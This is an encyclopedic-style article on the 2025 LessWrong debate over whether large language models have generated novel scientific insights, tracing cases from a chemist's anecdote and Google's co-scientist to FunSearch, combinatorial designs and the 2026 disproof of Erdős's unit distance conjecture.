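# "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?": the 2025 LessWrong question by Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth, and the debate that followed

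## The question and what its two authors expected

Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth posted the question "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?" on 23 February 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. Readers of a LessWrong question post can submit answers as well as ordinary comments. This one drew about forty comments.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of writing, the training data, adjusting it until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason in written steps before answering. Because the training data include so much of what people have ever published, it is hard to tell whether an LLM worked out a clever answer or whether someone had already written it down in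 a text the model was trained on. Demski and Wyeth wanted to know of any case in which an LLM's insight was not already in its training data.

Demski and Wyeth cared about the question because it bears on AI timelines, which are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including making discoveries. If LLMs can only rearrange what people already know, making them larger may never produce AGI, and AGI could be a long way off.

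The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already raised this puzzle in August 2023, when he interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel said that LLMs had memorised more or less all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much, he argued, would surely notice when two known facts about a symptom pointed to a cure. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He attributed this mostly to the models' level of skill, which he said would rise with scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data. But he admitted that he had no real answer to why such a huge advantage in memory had not already led to discoveries.

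In February 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok returned to the exchange in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He had quipped in 2023 that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". That now seemed "less clear" to him, and Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer.

### Wyeth's claim

Wyeth is a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents. Marcus Hutter, a founder of that theory, is an adviser. On 13 February 2025, ten days before the question went up, *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) argued that LLMs had failed a crucial test because they "have never done anything important." Wyeth said they had proved no theorem anyone cares about, written nothing anyone would want to read in ten years, and, despite all their memorised knowledge, made "precisely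 zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". A footnote exempted narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Wyeth wrote that small teams of very smart people with computers can solve hard problems, and that this has little to do with AGI.

Wyeth called the test a crux, a point that would change a person's overall view if it turned out otherwise. Wyeth argued that if intelligence were a single quantity that engineers keep increasing, a system that knows more than any human and has discovered nothing would make no sense. Intelligence must therefore consist of several distinct functions, some of which LLMs lack. Wyeth did not claim to know which, but suspected efficient learning within a conversation, learning that carries over from one conversation to the next, and coherent planning over long periods. The history of the field gave a rough guide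 to how long the missing functions might take. More than fifty years separate the perceptron, the first trainable neural network of 1958, from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and that progress took new ideas as well as bigger computers. Decades was therefore the natural guess for AGI.

Wyeth still did not think LLMs were mere parrots. The post compares the training data to a net stretched through the space of all possible questions. The net is dense, but its strands are infinitely thin, so nearly every question misses them and lands close to one. The model then answers by applying the methods that belong to that strand. This is why Wyeth went into the question post expecting that LLMs could use standard methods to solve problems they had never seen, but could not do novel research.

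The explanation of *why* they cannot was the weakest part of the post. Wyeth argued that training on next-token prediction makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible, since the network does a fixed amount of computation on each token and then moves on. A commenter, hmys, pointed out that an LLM can look back at its own internal states for every earlier token, so training rewards it for computing things at one word that will only become useful a hundred words later. Wyeth conceded that this undid "a fairly load-bearing part of my model" and corrected the post. Another commenter, williawa, then defended some of the original point by noting that no single chain of computation in the network can be longer than its number of layers, so the model can think for longer only by writing down its intermediate thoughts.

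Reasoning models do that, and by early 2025 companies were training them with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when its attempt succeeds. When a reader asked about these models, Wyeth answered that nobody knew how to make this training work well outside a narrow class of tasks, which included better coding assistance but not autonomous discovery. This is a forecast about engineering and no longer follows from how LLMs are built.

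A reader called AnthonyC objected that almost no humans pass Wyeth's test either, though they all have much the same brain. Wyeth partly agreed, but replied that failure is more surprising in an LLM because it knows so much more than any person. Wyeth added that LLMs also fell short of ordinary people, since they couldn't carry out a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. The first point repeats Patel's puzzle. It works as an argument only if LLMs really have made no discoveries, and Demski had heard of a case that suggested otherwise.

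### The chemist's story and the terms of the question

Demski works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and when one agent can justifiably trust another. According to Demski's mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Demski's best-known work is *Embedded Agency*, written with Scott Garrabrant.

In a comment under Wyeth's post, Demski told a story heard "through the grapevine". A chemist trying to synthesise a chemical could not get one step to work, and searching the internet did not help. The chemist eventually asked an LLM, which gave a plausible causal explanation of the problem and suggested a modified setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from a web page, but further searches using details from the answer found nobody discussing it.

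In the comment, Demski drew a "weak conclusion" from this: the model had probably learned a good enough causal picture of chemistry, generalising from only loosely related material, to come up with the fix itself. If so, LLMs had produced more than zero novel scientific insights.

Demski heard the story second-hand, without the names of the chemist, the compound or the model. A failed search is also poor evidence that an idea is absent from the training data, particularly when the idea is the sort of practical laboratory knowledge found in old theses and supplementary files. The story did not persuade Wyeth, who months later, in the comments on *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay about the same puzzle, called it and one other example "pretty weak" and was surprised that nobody had yet mentioned anything more convincing.

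Demski was not relying on the story either, and wrote the question post to check it. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the rumour, or cite any other case of an LLM generating an insight that helps with a scientific or mathematical project and is not available anywhere else, adding in brackets "seemingly absent from the training data". The word "seemingly" matters because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. In practice, a claim of novelty rests on experts not having met the idea before and on searches finding no earlier source. The requirement that the insight help with a project rules out trivial successes, since any model can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

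### Demski's case and the unnamed city

Demski thought "yes" was a plausible answer, though not a certain one, and had a reason that did not depend on the chemist. Representing the things a text is about helps a model predict the text, so Demski expected the predictive core of an LLM to contain a substantial "world-model", pieced together from information scattered across many documents. Such a model can imply facts that no single document states, much as a map drawn from many travellers' reports can show that two towns are neighbours even if no traveller has visited both.

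Demski's evidence came from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024). Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset of their own. The dataset covered five cities, identified only by meaningless labels such as "City 50337". Each entry gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and a city the model already knew. One entry, for example, put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but nothing in the data named them. Treutlein and colleagues also left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one, so that the model could not just pick up a neighbour's name, and added noise to the distances so that none would exactly match a figure memorised from the web.

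Distances to a few well-spread cities are enough to locate Paris on a globe. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a single pass through about 5,000 entries for each place, then asked it which city the label stood for. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had no room to write out its reasoning. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, it named the right city 56% of the time. When asked what people commonly eat in City 50337, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it put 57% of its probability on the right one.

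As a control, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same entries into the prompt of a model without the extra training, again without allowing written reasoning, and the model essentially failed to identify the places. So the fine-tuned model had probably linked the label to Paris during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the geometry when asked.

Results on four other tasks were similar but more mixed. After training on single coin flips, models could indicate whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden arithmetic function, they could often write the function as code, even one as arbitrary as x + 883, though they struggled when a function combined multiplication and addition. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, the models performed poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on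 all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tried on both. They still called the ability unreliable and noted that they had built special datasets to bring it out. Ordinary training data are far messier, which might make such inferences harder, or easier because of the greater variety.

Demski cautioned that the setup is artificial, because humans already knew the answers. It left open whether LLMs synthesise any *new* knowledge in this way. The experiment also fell short of a discovery because the model already had information about Paris, including its country and its food, and learned only that an unfamiliar label referred to it. The hidden functions were likewise built from arithmetic that was common in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can hold a fact that no document states, but much weaker evidence that it can form an idea nobody has had.

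Later work bears on how far to trust facts that a model infers this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites the result alongside a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to display even when no training document describes it, so the ability is not limited to maps and coins. But in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested five LLMs on a related ability, drawing implications from new training facts by associating concepts that occur together in them. They found that this produces true generalisations when the concepts are causally connected and false ones when they are not. If that holds more widely, a world-model of Demski's kind will contain plausible errors mixed in with true facts that nobody has written down, and someone will still have to separate them.

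### One insight, or a steady supply

That last problem is close to an objection in the thread from Thane Ruthenis, a fellow sceptic who wrote in *A Bear Case* that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. Ruthenis thought Demski and Wyeth were asking the wrong question, because LLMs had of course produced some insights across the whole world and several years of use. Even a generator of random words will hit on an insight if it runs for long enough. To Ruthenis, the important question was whether anyone could get an LLM to generate genuine insights *and recognise them* autonomously, at least as often as human scientists do. Ruthenis had the impression that nobody could, since otherwise there would have been news of massive changes in how scientists work.

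Wyeth agreed, and added that if a user feeds an LLM enough hints and it offers ten solutions, one of them will sound right. Demski objected that Wyeth's post had taken a different position. He thought it made some sense to base a forecast about AGI on whether LLMs can reliably produce novel insights, but the post had said explicitly that they had never produced one. Demski argued that a theory that strongly predicts zero cases should lose credibility when someone finds one, though he did not think it obvious that there had been any. The chemist's story had surprised him, even allowing for the fact that people pass on only the striking stories.

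Demski had the stronger argument about the original wording, because one good example would refute a claim of "precisely zero". Wyeth replied that "scientific insight" has several readings, and that the post had been trying to point at a specific type of thinking that LLMs seemed literally incapable of. Elsewhere in the thread, Wyeth described the standard as "conceptual knowledge production" and allowed that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

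By this point the participants were arguing about three separate questions. The *existence question* is whether an LLM has ever produced a novel insight, and a single well-documented case settles it. Ruthenis's *rate question* is whether LLMs can produce and recognise insights on their own at least as often as human scientists. No single case can settle that, because the answer depends on how many failures there are for each success and how much of the work a human did. Wyeth's reply raises the question of *conceptual novelty*, which is whether an LLM has introduced a new idea, definition or method that others must learn, as opposed to a new result assembled from known methods. If the chemist's story is true, the answer to the existence question is yes, but the rate question remains unsettled. The story has no bearing on conceptual novelty, since the fix was humdrum by the chemist's own account.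 An LLM could likewise meet one of Wyeth's two standards without meeting the other, because an open conjecture can sometimes be proved with only familiar tools.

Wyeth's personal plans also depended on the answer. By mid-2025, Wyeth put the chance of AGI within the next few years below 50%, but high enough to set aside long-term goals such as academic success and get safety research out as fast as possible. Earlier, AnthonyC had asked Wyeth to imagine that OpenAI released a new model that summer and that by winter it was the lead author of, or at least the main contributor to, a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. Wyeth replied that if the results were true and at least somewhat novel, "this would completely change my mind".

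## The examples offered in 2025 and the objections to them

Nobody who answered Demski's question offered a paper of that kind. Their examples came from biology and mathematics, and the biological ones sounded more impressive but were much harder to check.

### An idea about exhausted T cells

One commenter passed on a report about o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist with close to 30,000 citations. Unutmaz works on cancer treatments that use engineered T cells, the immune cells that destroy infected or cancerous cells. These T cells often stop working inside solid tumours, a problem immunologists call exhaustion. He asked o1-pro for solutions that a laboratory could study in 3D-printed breast tumour tissue. His prompt listed several kinds of solution to consider and suggested borrowing ideas from battle royale games, in which players fight until one is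 left.

Unutmaz was most impressed by the ninth idea in the series, which was to put T cells through escalating challenges so that they adapt or fail, with an emphasis on the timing of those challenges. Part of the idea was that current therapies might exhaust T cells by stimulating them too often. He wrote that no earlier model had taken time into account like this, and that GPT-4o and o1-preview had mostly given him ideas he could have had himself.

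The commenter who posted the report admitted to lacking the expertise to judge it. Another pointed out that Unutmaz was an early tester for OpenAI with a reputation for enthusiasm about AI, so his impressions should be taken with "a pound of salt". A third asked whether the suggestions had worked, and nobody could say. The evidence is also weak because Unutmaz supplied the analogy with games, picked one idea out of at least nine, and was the only judge of its novelty. The remark about intervals was not in his prompt, though, and a laboratory could test it. Until one does, an expert's surprise is only weak evidence that the remark is new and hardly any evidence that it is true.

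### The stolen tails

In the other biological case, the scientists had finished years of experiments before they consulted an AI system. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that latches on to particular kinds of bacteria. One family of these DNA elements, the cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), makes its own shells but no tails. Each phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species. The Imperial team had worked out why. When a host cell bursts, it releases tailless shells, which pick up loose tails from various phages outside the cell, and the tail determines which bacteria the shell can enter.

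Google had meanwhile built its AI co-scientist, in which several agents running on its Gemini models propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and improve the best. Costa first gave it an open question about conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one bacterium to another. It returned five hypotheses, but testing even the best would have taken many months. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, he and Penadés explained that Penadés had thought of a quicker test. They could ask about the cf-PICIs, because the team already had the answer but had not yet published it. Two days later, the system again returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread by attaching to the tails of different phages. Penadés was so startled that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

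A commenter in the thread wanted to know exactly what the team had put in the prompt. The system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Google's later account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, calls this "only minimal background information". But the material included a 2023 paper by the same team on how these elements steal phage tails, according to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*. The team believed in 2023 that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, so the system only had to drop that restriction to reach the right answer. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist.

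Perhaps the system overlooked the restriction, as New Scientist suggested. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, wrote more kindly that the researchers' assumptions did not burden it. The output doesn't show which description is fairer, because it left out how the shells come to meet the tails. Penadés said in the interview that the team's mistake for many years was assuming that whatever leaves the cell is already a complete, infective particle. The system gave the correct conclusion without the idea the team had been missing, that what leaves the cell may be incomplete. It did recommend looking at the adapter and the connector, two proteins that the team already knew control which tails fit.

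Even with the hints, the answer was not obvious. The team gave the same problem to other AI systems and none solved it, even when some were given the paper describing the answer. The best candidate for a new idea may be a different hypothesis, that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, which the team has started to investigate. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories, which makes those hypotheses useful suggestions but not yet discoveries.

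In another early trial of the co-scientist, Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked it for drug targets against liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that scientists already knew the proposed drugs worked against fibrosis, and that there was "nothing new here". Two of the three drugs that Peltz took from the co-scientist's answer showed promise in lab-grown human liver tissue. Neither of the two he chose himself did, although they had more published support. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. Peltz told Dolan that among more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, he found only two that had directly investigated it. Because of those two papers, the suggestion fails Demski's requirement that an insight be available nowhere else, even though it did better than an expert's own choices.

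### Cap sets and packing arrays

In mathematics, a result can be new beyond reasonable doubt. A commenter proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a record-breaking *cap set*. In eight dimensions, the points are the 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to make it as large as possible. The largest known in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

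It did so by evolving computer programs. A fixed piece of code went through the points in an order set by a function the LLM wrote, and added each point that did not complete a line. The system ran each function, measured the resulting cap set, then showed the LLM some of the best functions so far and asked for a better one. Of the millions of programs generated, a few produced the 512-point set. The commenter conceded that the problem is not hugely important, but mathematicians had cared about it beforehand. Researchers using other LLMs have found the result hard to reproduce.

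Wyeth called this "a very non-central example" of an LLM proving something, because the model wrote programs as one component of a larger system, which proved the result. Wyeth also doubted that DeepMind could keep running FunSearch to get more theorems, having heard of nothing that built on it. But *Using Reasoning Models to Generate Search Heuristics that Solve Open Instances* (2025) notes that in April 2025, two months after the thread, researchers reported using FunSearch to improve the best known deletion codes, which protect messages against lost symbols, in three cases. The point about components is harder to dismiss, because the rest of the system had to run the LLM's functions to identify the good ones, although it would have had no functions to run without the LLM.

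The same commenter also offered their own work on combinatorial designs, which are arrangements of symbols that must obey strict rules. One such design is a packing array, a grid in which no two rows agree in more than one column. Mathematicians had proved that a packing array with fourteen columns and nine symbols can have at most 21 rows, but the largest known had 20. Rosin (2025), in *Using Code Generation to Solve Open Instances of Combinatorial Design Problems*, gave GPT-4o the definition and asked it fifty times for twenty strategies and a program for each. Rosin's system tuned the thousand programs, tested them on cases with known solutions, and ran the best two on the open cases for 48 hours, while a separate program checked every design. One of the two programs built an array with 21 rows, the proven maximum.

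The system solved open cases for six of the sixteen types of design. Rosin had already solved such cases by hand for two of the six, to have something to develop the system on. Most of the programs were useless. In a failed run with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37 of the 50 programs that used one promising method stopped immediately because they miscounted their own inputs. Several of the successful programs used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. It usually does so less often as a setting called the temperature falls. The successful programs often held the temperature constant, but the LLM's descriptions of its strategies never explained why that would help, and Rosin thought it looked like "an accidental feature that ends up performing well".

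Rosin says that the system applies standard methods and invents none, and that people could have done the same experiments by hand but had made little effort to. This is almost exactly what Wyeth had predicted LLMs could do. It also exposes a problem with Wyeth's wording, because the result comes close to meeting one of his standards but not the other. An LLM-written program settled whether the 21-row array exists, which was a real open question that nobody had constructed for the purpose, and this is close to settling an open conjecture. But nobody would call the result "conceptual knowledge production".

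### A theorem about networks

*Lattice-Valued Bottleneck Duality* (Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, 2024), a paper by three mathematicians at the University of Pennsylvania, was the example that slightly changed Wyeth's view. It extends a classical theorem about networks whose links vary in width. A route from a source to a target is only as good as its narrowest link. A cut is the set of links that lead from a part of the network containing the source to the rest, which contains the target. The classical theorem is that the narrowest link on the best route has the same width as the widest link in the most restrictive cut.

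Ghrist and colleagues replaced the widths with elements of a distributive lattice, a system of values in which some pairs may not be comparable. If each link can carry a certain set of goods, for instance, a route can deliver the goods that all its links carry, and a cut lets through whatever at least one of its links carries. The theorem becomes

$$\bigvee_{P}\,\bigwedge_{e \in P} c(e) \;=\; \bigwedge_{C}\,\bigvee_{e \in C} c(e),$$

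where $P$ runs over routes, $C$ over cuts, and $c(e)$ is the value of link $e$. In the example, $\bigwedge$ keeps the goods that sets have in common and $\bigvee$ pools them.

An appendix reconstructs the role of the LLMs from chat logs. In August 2024 Ghrist asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether anyone had recast a related theorem, on the maximum flow through a network, in terms of lattices. After a long conversation Claude proposed definitions and a conjecture that Ghrist found surprising and elegant. The conjecture omitted a necessary condition, that the lattice be distributive, and GPT-4o later suggested that some such condition might be essential. At the start of September the authors turned to the simpler statement above, from which the rest follows. A few days later GPT-4o and Claude found a counterexample that showed why the statement needs the condition. The authors proved the statement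 themselves in two ways.

The models had much more trouble with proofs. Claude, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini produced a string of wrong ones, and GPT-4o called one flawed attempt "largely correct" and suggested sending it to a journal. On 13 September the mathematicians tried o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, and gave it a faulty proof that Claude had written. It found errors and wrote a correction, but with an inequality backwards. When they pointed that out, it produced a new proof in 43 seconds. It had not seen the human proofs. Ghrist and colleagues thought the new proof clearer and more elegant than their own, and printed it with small corrections.

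However, the proof printed in October 2024 has a gap. Its central step swaps the order of $\bigwedge$ over cuts and $\bigvee$ over routes, which is not valid for every table of values, even when the values are ordinary numbers. In a two-by-two table with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other, the smallest row maximum is 1 but the largest column minimum is 0. The theorem itself is true. Used correctly, distributivity turns the right-hand side into a pool over every way of choosing one link from each cut. The chosen links must always include a complete route, since otherwise the points they reach from the source would define a cut with no chosen link. The repair is short, but three mathematicians who admired the proof had missed the error.

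The commenter who raised this paper did not know about that error and was not especially impressed by the LLMs' contributions. But the commenter argued that the models had offered an interesting conjecture and a fresh line of proof while being bad at routine correctness, which was not how Wyeth's theory predicted they would fail. Human mathematicians also think up several half-formed generalisations, reject most of them, and notice something useful as the last one fails. If an LLM supplies the candidates and a person filters them, the commenter argued, the two have created the insight together. Anyone who gives the human all the credit until the machine can do everything alone will then see a sudden leap where progress was gradual.

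Wyeth accepted that nothing disqualified the example, and said that such collaborations would be convincing if they began to out-compete mathematicians working alone. But Wyeth pointed out that the humans had proved the result first, and a reply to Ghrist on X suggested that it might not be new. Wyeth's impression from trying to use LLMs in research was that they always seem "almost useful" for mathematics but never become so. Ghrist and colleagues partly support this, writing that working without AI "surely would have been simpler", but they also write that without it they would not have known the results. Wyeth's point about priority counts against o1-mini's proof but not against Claude's conjecture, which came before any human proof unless the result had already been published.

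### Luck, hints and credit

The commenters applied much the same tests to every case: whether anyone had published the idea before, how much the prompt gave away, how many bad suggestions came with the good one, whether anything besides an expert's favorable opinion had confirmed it, and who had done the decisive work. The 512-point cap set and the 21-row array do well on all but the last test, which the thread had no agreed way to judge. Unutmaz's idea does badly on nearly all of them.

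The more suggestions there are, the more likely it is that at least one will look like an insight by chance. Suppose that an expert who already knows the answer would accept one guess in ten as close enough to it. Among five guesses, the chance that at least one will look like an insight is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Among twenty, it is about 88%. The same applies to anecdotes. If twenty chemists each try one suggestion with a one-in-ten chance of working, at least one of them will probably have a success to report, and the failures will go unreported.

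One commenter raised this objection to the co-scientist's five hypotheses. It is weaker in that case than it first appears, because the system itself ranked the matching hypothesis first. On these made-up numbers, the top-ranked hypothesis would match by luck 10% of the time, while at least one of the five would match 41% of the time.

Another commenter replied that the objection fails for any problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. If a blind guess has one chance in 10¹⁸ of being right, a million guesses have only about one chance in a trillion. A checking program also rejects answers that only sound right. FunSearch made millions of attempts, but they weren't blind, since each could build on the best so far. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the cap set result, and the remaining dispute is over how much credit the LLM deserves.

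Luck was also part of why Wyeth later called the examples "pretty weak" in the discussion of Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming*. Wyeth would have found many stories like the chemist's convincing, but a single one looked like a lucky guess. The other example, a mathematical result, filled in a step that the researchers could have done themselves with standard techniques. A commenter replied that one example was enough to refute Wyeth, lucky or not, but agreed that luck would be very bad in practice because the next insight could take a long time. The commenter's logic is sound, but it requires a confirmed example, and nobody had confirmed the chemist's.

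## Discoveries made with language models in 2026

*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a commentary published by the research organisation RAND on 10 June 2025, predicted a long dispute. It argued that an AI was unlikely to deliver an "incontrovertible slam-dunk demonstration" soon, because words like "novel" and "useful" are vague. Some experts would call an idea groundbreaking, others would call it obvious, and nobody would be able to say how much of it came from the LLM. The commentary considered pure mathematics the most likely place for an early success, since a computer can check a proof.

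In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think the models were "there yet". Slashdot covered the remark in *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026), but a reader there pointed out that Weil had been talking about a "game-changing" discovery.

Demski had asked for much less, and an LLM had probably achieved it three weeks earlier. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many open problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave batches of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the model had solved Problem 333, but a few hours later another user found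 that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used a second AI tool to certify the proof.

Sceptics still had plenty of reason for doubt. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

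### The list in the thread

A later answer to Demski's question lists AI results in mathematics up to 30 July 2026. One entry concerns an open problem that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had worked on for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it for odd values of a certain number m. "It seems that I'll have to revise my opinions about 'generative AI'", Knuth wrote in a note that Willison (2026) quotes. Ho Boon Suan then solved the even case with GPT-5.4 Pro, and Keston Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude together to find simpler constructions for both cases.

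OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about fifty years old. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, some collection of loops runs over every link exactly twice. The model took just under an hour, running 64 copies in parallel.

A third discovery, by Tencent's research agent Hyra, concerns how many different sums and how many different differences the members of a finite set of whole numbers can form. By a 1969 theorem, the number of sums can grow at most as the square of the number of differences. For more than fifty years, the best examples barely exceeded the power 1.1. Hyra found a construction showing that the exponent 2 cannot be lowered, and Tencent published a formal proof.

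The list also includes the unit distance problem, which is the best case to study closely because OpenAI had outside experts examine it publicly.

### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points along a line give n − 1 such pairs and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that diagonals count too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. Since 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², each point away from the edge has twelve neighbours at distance 1, where the ordinary grid gives it four. With larger numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways, the count rises to

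$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and most mathematicians believed him. The best upper bound anyone had proved, from 1984, was far higher, at about $n^{4/3}$.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

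The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with the integers of larger number systems called number fields. Each integer in such a field corresponds to several complex numbers, f of them if each pair of mirror images is counted once, so it marks a point in a space with f complex coordinates. All the integers, divided by a fixed whole number, form a regular lattice in that space.

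Suppose this lattice contains a large set U of numbers that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only the first coordinate of each lattice point in a region of radius R gives a set of points in the plane. Adding a member of U to a lattice point moves the corresponding point in the plane by exactly 1. If the lattice point was at least 1 inside the edge of the region, the sum is still in the region. Each such point therefore has one partner at distance 1 for every member of U.

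In the simplified proof, the number of points n and the number of unit distances ν satisfy

$$n \le \left(\frac{9R^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{f}, \qquad 2\nu \ge \left(\frac{u\pi R^2}{4v\delta^2}\right)^{f}.$$

Here δ is a minimum separation between lattice points (not the δ in the exponent above), v measures how thinly the lattice is spread, and U has at least $u^f$ members. R and δ cancel in the ratio of the two brackets, so the second bracket is larger whenever u > 36v/π. If this holds and u, v and δ stay fixed as f grows, the number of pairs outgrows the number of points by a fixed power, and the conjecture is false.

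The remaining step is to find fields with ever larger f in which v stays fixed and u is big enough. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite towers of fields whose lattices don't thin out. To get U, one picks an ordinary prime number that splits into many factors in every field of the tower, then combines those factors in different ways. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101. The model used a more complicated version with many primes, and after reading it, Will Sawin of Princeton saw that one is enough.

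This simplified version exceeds the exponent 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's separate refinement raises the exponent to 1.014. The true value could lie anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3, so the problem remains open even though Erdős's conjecture has been disproved.

### How much of it was the model's own

According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added proof-search system. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People also chose the problems and confirmed the answer, but they didn't supply the idea, unlike in the cases of Ghrist's theorem and the co-scientist's hypothesis about phage tails.

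OpenAI later measured how often the model succeeds, and Understanding AI reports that it solves the problem about half the time at the largest budget. Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also solve it when given a small hint.

Most of the ingredients were old. Alon and colleagues trace the step that produces U to an argument of Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the control over how primes split to work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They identify letting the degree of the field go to infinity as a new ingredient. Sawin explains that people had missed it because the natural calculation in any fixed field gives exactly Erdős's bound, so there is no sign that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" and made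 no progress.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's. But without the model's proof, they had no particular reason to look. She also objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, and notes that a model is in some sense "familiar" with all of it.

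The result meets Demski's terms even though its ingredients were familiar. The training data may well have contained all of them, but most of what people had written about the problem pointed to the opposite answer. The idea was also useful to others. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. The result also meets one of Wyeth's two standards, a proof that settles an open conjecture nobody had constructed for the purpose. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The answer to the existence question is yes. The objection that the model only recombined known ideas is about conceptual novelty, which is a separate question.

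### Later results

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's counterexample is in three dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check it by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

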